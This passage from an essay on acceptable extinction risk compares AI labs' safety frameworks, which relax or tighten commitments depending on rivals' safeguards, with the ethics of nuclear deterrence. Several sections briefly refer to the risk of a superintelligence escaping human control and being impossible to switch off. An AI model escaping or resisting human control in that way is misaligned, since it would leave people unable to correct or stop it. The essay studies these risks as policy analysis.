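People disagree about whether a real company could keep that much influence. A research institute might not have access to the most capable models, which Amodei considers the most useful to study. It would also have less money and less influence over the industry. But people who use the argument from rivals should at least consider such options, because an option that lowers total risk without creating any risk of its own passes both the added-risk test and the net-change test.

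### Baselines in company rules

The largest AI companies have written rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. These rules also cover disasters much smaller than extinction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, beyond what they could get from tools available in 2021. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a company instead compared each new model with the one before, the baseline would rise with every release. A fixed date prevents this, so a model that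 can help make a weapon still counts as dangerous even if other models can already do so.

Meta's change of wording shows how much the baseline matters. In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model's danger depended on whether it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If five companies had equally dangerous models, an attacker could use any of them, so arguably none would uniquely enable the attack. Parfit's two shooters would make the same mistake if each claimed innocence because the other's bullet was enough to kill. In the current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the plan, which could be true of all five.

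Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for what a model could do without protective measures. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures give their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. For example, if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a less secure company, strong security at Google will do little to protect the public.

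### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic go further and say what they may do if other developers are less careful. OpenAI calls this "marginal risk", meaning the risk that its own model adds to what is already there. It may require weaker safeguards for a type of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI sets three conditions:

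- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show this.

The last condition would also require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again if the rival's became as strong as its own. These rules may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It was still using the existing levels in September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

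According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

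Anthropic's current policy has two sets of safety standards. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. In effect, Anthropic aims for the best option open to all developers but limits what it promises based on how its rivals behave.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still justify going ahead partly by comparison with other companies. It then has to explain how its models and protections compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy also need approval from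 the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. The most important ones cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
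| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when no commitment applies |

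The second row resembles the promise L ought to make, since Anthropic would hold itself to a high standard if everyone else did. But one careless competitor would release it from that promise. The last row is also the situation people worry about most.

### The case for these provisions

The argument for them is strongest when a dangerous ability is already available to everyone. Suppose anyone can download a rival's model that helps people make a known poison. If another company blocked all questions about the relevant chemistry, poisoners would use the free model, and the filter would mainly inconvenience chemists and doctors.

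Safeguards can also require extra computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power a task requires. A rival without such monitoring can do a fifth more work with the same chips. If careful companies use this extra computing power for years and careless ones don't, the careless ones may end up building the most powerful systems. Anthropic warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

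Admitting in advance that a promise has limits also has some merit. A company that promises to pause whatever happens may quietly reinterpret the promise when a rival overtakes it. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers this candour the key aim of the new risk reports. If Anthropic does as it says, governments will at least learn that the industry as a whole is dangerous.

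### The case against them

The reasoning about poison doesn't apply to an AI that might escape human control. Once a recipe is public, a second copy adds little danger, but a second uncontrollable AI is another chance of disaster. So a rival's carelessness is a reason for stronger safeguards, unless launching the second system would stop the first. Yet OpenAI's provision covers self-improving AI as well as biology and cybersecurity. The provision requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which ought to rule out most such cases, but only if OpenAI estimates the risk correctly.

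Even for misuse, that condition has the same weakness as giving each company its own risk allowance, because changes too small to matter alone can add up. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the less careful developer would stop it from becoming the least careful, but would still let it move much closer to that developer's level of care.

Companies also have to judge their rivals, although they are poorly placed to do so and have an interest in the answer. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Its definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable is disputed. The companies could avoid them if they could agree on joint caution. The requirement to report what it has done to encourage regulation helps a little, because it gives Anthropic a reason to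 try to change the baseline while relying on it. Requiring the board's approval helps less, since the directors also have a duty to the company.

Conditional promises may also make rivals less willing to hold back. If each company will be careful only when it has strong evidence that all the others are, none may ever go first. An unconditional promise is harder to keep but gives the others something to rely on. Fortune (2025) reports that when the framework appeared, critics singled out OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements".

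Companies can sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants industry-wide rules.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best "given the alternatives" and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". A regulator has good reason to judge these separately. It might let L continue for now, because shutting down L alone would raise the risk from 11.5% to 12%, while working to hold every company to the standards that would lower the risk to 6%.

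## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Governments have accepted some risk of human extinction since the 1940s to avoid other disasters. Manhattan Project physicists were the first to face the question of whether to accept such a risk, because they worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that an explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to make the surrounding air fuse too.

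### The Trinity test and Compton's threshold

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Los Alamos issued their work as a report in 1946, the year after the first test. The reaction could spread only if newly heated air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming in one version that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. Even so, they found that the air always lost energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but the bombs then under consideration were far too small to produce them.

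Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed the project's plutonium research in Chicago, on his first reaction to the danger. He later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, gave a less absolute version, reporting that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

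There are good reasons to doubt Buck's figure. The 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no probability of disaster. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, he recalled that Konopinski had shown it was impossible. The figure also fits badly with Compton's own remark, which allows for no chance of disaster.

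Even if Compton did set that limit, nobody could have shown that the risk was below it, because that would have required almost perfect confidence in a calculation that could have been wrong. Nine years later, Los Alamos seriously underestimated the force of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. It expected the equivalent of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons because a form of lithium that the designers had thought inert took part in the reaction.

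The physicists still had an advantage over AI developers. They knew what would have to happen for the atmosphere to burn, so they could calculate whether it would, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

### Red or dead

Compton compared extinction with conquest by the Nazis. After the war, people made the same comparison with the Soviet Union in place of the Nazis, and asked whether it would be better to be "red" or dead.

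The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave both answers at different times. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, quotes an article from October 1945 in which Russell preferred the chaos of atomic war to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. Over the next three years, Russell repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He reasoned that a short war while only one side had atomic bombs would be less terrible than a much larger war after both had them.

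Russell wrongly assumed that the United States could win a preventive war quickly. It had only two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, no bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks that a preventive war would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Soviet army in control of continental Western Europe, which is what Russell most wanted to avoid. The size of the stockpile was secret, but Lackey argues that Russell should have realised he might not know it. People who want to launch an AI before a rival does are often in a similar position, because they don't know how close the rival is to launching.

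By 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and Russell had changed his mind. He debated the philosopher Sidney Hook that year in the American magazine *New Leader*. Russell said that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement, the West should disarm even if communists then took over, because people could recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Hook thought that saying so would encourage the Soviet Union to demand surrender, and that a West visibly willing to fight would probably never have to. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers also refused to put survival first. He thought totalitarian rule was as grave a threat as the bomb because it would destroy what made life worth living.

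In a 1962 symposium in *Partisan Review*, Hook rejected the choice between war and surrender as false. He was right that no government had to choose between certain war and certain conquest, since every policy carried some chance of each. Surrender would not have guaranteed peace. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, though both countries were communist and had nuclear weapons.

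But if both sides had followed Hook's advice, neither would have backed down. Russell compared the standoff to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver does best by holding firm while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both die.

Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), also replies to people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule. Conquest would leave them free to choose death, whereas a nuclear war would also kill people who would have preferred to live. So someone who cares about liberty has a reason to think the war worse than conquest.

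### Kavka's defence of deterrence

A separate question is whether it can be right to intend a retaliation that would itself be wrong. David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), thought this question was irrelevant to the deterrence the United States actually practised.

In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka framed the choice between deterrence and disarmament more precisely. A superpower that keeps its nuclear weapons risks nuclear war. If it gives them up, it risks domination by its rival, which is a lesser disaster but a more likely one. Kavka asked which option a utilitarian should choose, counting the interests of everyone in the world.

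Utilitarians usually multiply how bad each outcome would be by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Kavka thought this method, known as maximising expected utility, was not plausible here because nobody has reliable figures for either the probabilities or the harms. People can say with some confidence only that nuclear war would be worse than conquest, and that conquest after disarming is likelier than war under deterrence.

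He also rejected maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. If disarming ruled out nuclear war, maximin would require disarming, even if the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion and conquest without deterrence were certain. People following the rule would ignore what they know about which disaster is more likely.

Kavka's alternative, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, is to choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. He meant it for cases in which the chooser has no reliable figures but trusts the rankings. He conceded that if nuclear war were likely under deterrence, there would be little hope of avoiding disaster altogether, and keeping the disaster small would matter more. But he thought war was unlikely, and concluded that a utilitarian could permit deterrence.

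The table gives an example with invented probabilities, assuming that war and conquest can't both happen.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Conquest | Either disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the arsenal | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Disarm | 0.5% | 12% | 12.5% |

Kavka's principle favours keeping the arsenal. Someone who trusted these figures could also calculate the expected harm. If nuclear war is L times as bad as conquest, disarming is better when:

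$$0.5L + 12 < 2L + 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L > 7.3$$

The principle can be applied without estimating L, which nobody can do. But it is plausible only if the two disasters are roughly comparable in severity. For example, nobody should accept a 2% chance of human extinction to avoid a 3% chance of losing one city.

Most nuclear wars would probably not cause extinction. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggest that between 1 in 54 (superforecasters) and 1 in 15 (specialists) would. If those rates are right, disarming in the example would reduce extinction risk by between 0.03 and 0.1 percentage points and raise the risk of conquest by 11 points. Someone who cared only about these two outcomes would disarm if they thought extinction more than about 400 times as bad as conquest on the superforecasters' figures, or more than 110 times as bad on the specialists'. Anyone who gives much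 weight to future generations may well think extinction is worse than that.

McMahan found a gap in Kavka's argument. Kavka assumes that war under deterrence is less likely than conquest after disarming, but the total chance of war or conquest could still be higher under deterrence. Suppose the chance of war under deterrence is 5% and the chance of conquest after disarming is 6%. If deterrence also leaves a 3% chance of conquest, and disarming leaves a 1% chance of war, the totals are 8% for deterrence and 7% for disarming. So the argument also depends on the chance of conquest under deterrence being small. Supporters of larger arsenals often denied that it was, warning that apparently minor weaknesses in the American position could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

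### Two arguments for disarmament

Lackey used utilitarian reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued in 1982 that an American arsenal would make a war much deadlier, because both sides would fire their weapons. Suppose a war between two armed superpowers would kill ten times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. Disarming would then reduce expected deaths unless it made an attack at least ten times as likely.

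Defenders of deterrence replied that an attack on a disarmed country would be nearly certain. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, thinks opponents have to answer this claim directly. He criticises the philosopher Anthony Kenny for dwelling on how terrible a nuclear war would be, when the main purpose of deterrence is to prevent one. In Lackey's view, the proper comparison is of how likely different ways of preventing war are to succeed. He would rather show that estimates of the likelihood of a Soviet attack are wrong than say that nobody knows the probabilities.

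He also held that a country needs to be nearly certain that deterrence will work, because the retaliation it threatens would be so terrible. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka answers that the acceptable chance of failure also depends on the severity of the attack that the threat prevents.

McMahan relies on a different rule. He thinks a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase isn't significantly greater than the reduction and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. He argues that the United States could meet this condition by giving up nuclear weapons and strengthening its other forces. The Soviet Union would then have no American missiles to destroy in a first strike, and no false alarm could cause an American launch.

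The main danger would be nuclear blackmail. McMahan expects that it would drive the United States and other countries to build new weapons, and that the Soviet Union would struggle to control a large and hostile population. He admits that the increase in the chance of conquest is "a matter of speculation". He says it might be rational to keep the weapons if conquest were almost certain after disarming.

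His argument relies heavily on concern for future generations. A defender of deterrence could say that people who are never born lose nothing, whereas people born under a tyranny suffer from it, so concern for our descendants is a reason to run the risk. McMahan answers with an argument from Derek Parfit. Like the trip to buy milk in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, a Soviet victory would change which children were born, and eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, the victory would not have made them worse off either. The reason to spare them tyranny must therefore be impersonal rather than based on harm to them, and from an impersonal point of view it matters more that future people exist at all.

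McMahan also argues that if creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy one must be a benefit, which gives people a moral reason to keep humanity going. But if only these benefits count, extinction is no worse than failing to settle a second planet, as long as the same number of people would miss out on life. McMahan explains that extinction is worse because it would also end human culture and take much of the meaning out of the last generation's lives.

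For the same reason, he doesn't think people's willingness to die for their country supports deterrence. A soldier who risks death may do so only because other people will live on.

McMahan claims only that disarming would be better than the deterrence of his day. He allows that a third policy, minimal deterrence, might be better than both. Under this policy, a country would keep the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack and use it for nothing else. That would make a war less likely to cause extinction, perhaps without making conquest more likely. It would also be a useful experiment, because the Soviet response would show whether disarming further was wise.

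### Refusing to play the odds

Jonathan Schell's rule against gambling with extinction was originally about nuclear weapons. He thought deterrence indefensible because it tries to save humanity by threatening to destroy it. Goodin objects to the gamble on other grounds in a 1985 essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. He argues that deterrence means "playing the odds without knowing the odds". The nuclear age had been too short to provide useful statistics, theories of how wars start contradicted each other, and experts couldn't even agree on whether a new weapon made war more or less likely.

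Goodin therefore wanted governments to ask what is possible instead of what is probable. In his view, if a policy can make all-out nuclear war impossible, and avoiding such a war matters at least as much as all the competing goals together, they should choose that policy. He thought either superpower could do this by giving up its nuclear weapons and keeping purely defensive forces, because a minimally rational rival would have no reason to destroy a country that couldn't threaten it. Smaller nuclear strikes would still be possible.

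The historian Marc Trachtenberg objected that if war had broken out around 1950, when the United States had an enormous advantage, it would almost certainly have dropped every bomb it had on the Soviet Union. Goodin replied that the bombing would have been a response to a Soviet invasion of Europe, and that a country with purely defensive forces couldn't carry out such an invasion.

But Goodin's argument depends on there being only two large arsenals. With more than two, he says, all but one of the countries would have to disarm. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and even a war between India and Pakistan might cause a nuclear winter, so the United States could no longer rule out a global catastrophe by disarming on its own.

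His rule is even harder to apply to extinction in general. A ban on superintelligence that everyone obeyed would make extinction by superintelligence impossible, but people could still die out from another cause, such as an engineered plague. Launching a superintelligence wouldn't make extinction impossible either. So the rule favours a ban only for someone who treats extinction by AI as a separate evil from extinction by anything else.

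Disarmament has risks of its own, as Nelson (2024) shows in a mathematical analysis. Even if a nuclear catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, preferring disarmament requires believing that the risks of getting rid of the weapons, and then of keeping the world free of them, are too small to outweigh the risk of keeping them. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, experts often don't know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk. Background risk creates the same difficulty for a ban on AI.

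### Nuclear ethics today

This argument has continued since the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had defended a limited form of deterrence in the 1980s, still thought it defensible in 2023 if governments never treated nuclear weapons as normal ones, tried to spare civilians, and worked to rely on the weapons less over time.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, proposed in the same year that the United States should stop threatening civilian populations and never plan a nuclear strike where a conventional weapon would be enough. Sparing cities would also reduce the soot that could cause a nuclear winter. Modern weapons make such restraint easier, since the newest version of the American B61 bomb can explode with as little as 2% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. But a leader may also be more willing to use a small weapon.

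Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, was more critical of deterrence in 2023. She wanted governments to look for a safer system because nobody can count on deterrence to work forever.

Many countries reject deterrence completely. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess the weapons or threaten to use them. It took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. The Catholic Church has also become stricter about deterrence. American bishops accepted it under certain conditions in 1983, but Pope Francis condemned even possessing nuclear weapons in 2017.

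The nuclear powers have mostly moved away from disarmament. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing, and New START expired four months later. Russia's war against Ukraine has also made disarming look more dangerous. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it had never had full control of them, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

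### How well the comparison with AI holds

Kavka and his critics were arguing about weapons that already existed. If the United States had disarmed, the Soviet Union would still have had thousands of warheads. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so if every country agreed not to build one, none would have to trust a rival to give one up. In Nelson's terms, reaching a world without superintelligence would be less risky than reaching a world without nuclear weapons. Keeping the world free of superintelligence might be harder, because better algorithms would make it easier to build one in secret.

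The closest nuclear parallel to the present is therefore 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. That year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and abolished atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later. The plan's failure suggests that an agreement on AI would not be easy to reach. But nobody has managed to abolish nuclear weapons since, which is a reason to seek an agreement on AI before a second country has the technology.

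Deterrence and AI are also supposed to prevent disasters in different ways. A nuclear arsenal works by threat, so it succeeds if nobody ever uses it. A government that loses confidence in deterrence can take its missiles off alert or dismantle some of them. A superintelligence would have to act in the world to cure diseases or stop a plague, and if it escaped human control, people might be unable to switch it off. Because a government can reconsider deterrence each year but may be unable to reverse the launch of a superintelligence, it should want much stronger evidence of safety before the launch.

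Russell's argument that people can recover from conquest has held up well. McMahan wrote in 1983 that Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell six years later. Extinction, by contrast, is permanent. The contrast might be smaller for AI, because a dictator with a superintelligence could watch everyone and might never lose power. Jaspers's fear is more plausible for such a regime than it was for the Soviet Union. But a permanent tyranny would still have to be nearly as bad as extinction to justify a similar risk of extinction, and many people would rather live under one than see everyone die.

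Supporters of AI sometimes want to use it to prevent extinction from another cause. In that case both disasters are human extinction, so neither is the lesser one, and the disagreement about how to compare war with conquest does not arise. Kavka's principle then recommends the option with the lowest total extinction risk. This is the net-change test, which would permit building AI only if AI lowered the total. If the aim is instead to stop China or the United States from dominating the world, the disagreement applies again, and a government would be accepting a risk of extinction to avoid something that people might survive.

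The world's survival in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test is only weak evidence that deterrence was a sound bet. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would have been a 46% chance of getting through those years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%, so survival favours the lower figure by a factor of only two. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow suggested in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". He was wrong, but the true risk could still have been high.

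Weiner (2023) criticises the common assumption that deterrence "fails safe" because leaders are cautious and safeguards work. She cites the researcher Benoît Pelopidas, who credits luck. Caution did play some part in the Cuban missile crisis. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy, despite the huge American advantage in weapons, and he quietly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey. But different mixes of caution and luck could have produced the same record of no nuclear war, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The record is even less useful as a guide to superintelligence, which nobody has launched yet.

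The size of the risk matters as well. Someone who accepts deterrence at the 0.55% extinction risk that nuclear specialists estimate has not thereby accepted a 10% risk from AI, which is 18 times as large. By the superforecasters' estimates, the risk from AI is only about five times as large as the risk from nuclear weapons, so deterrence would be a closer precedent.

Nuclear deterrence shows that a person can accept some extinction risk without being reckless if every alternative is also dangerous, which counts against the view that no such risk is ever acceptable. But a government could defend deterrence on these grounds only if it had also looked for something safer, such as a smaller arsenal or a treaty. A government that wants to build superintelligence because its rivals might do so has the same duty, and it should start by seeking an agreement that none of them will build it.
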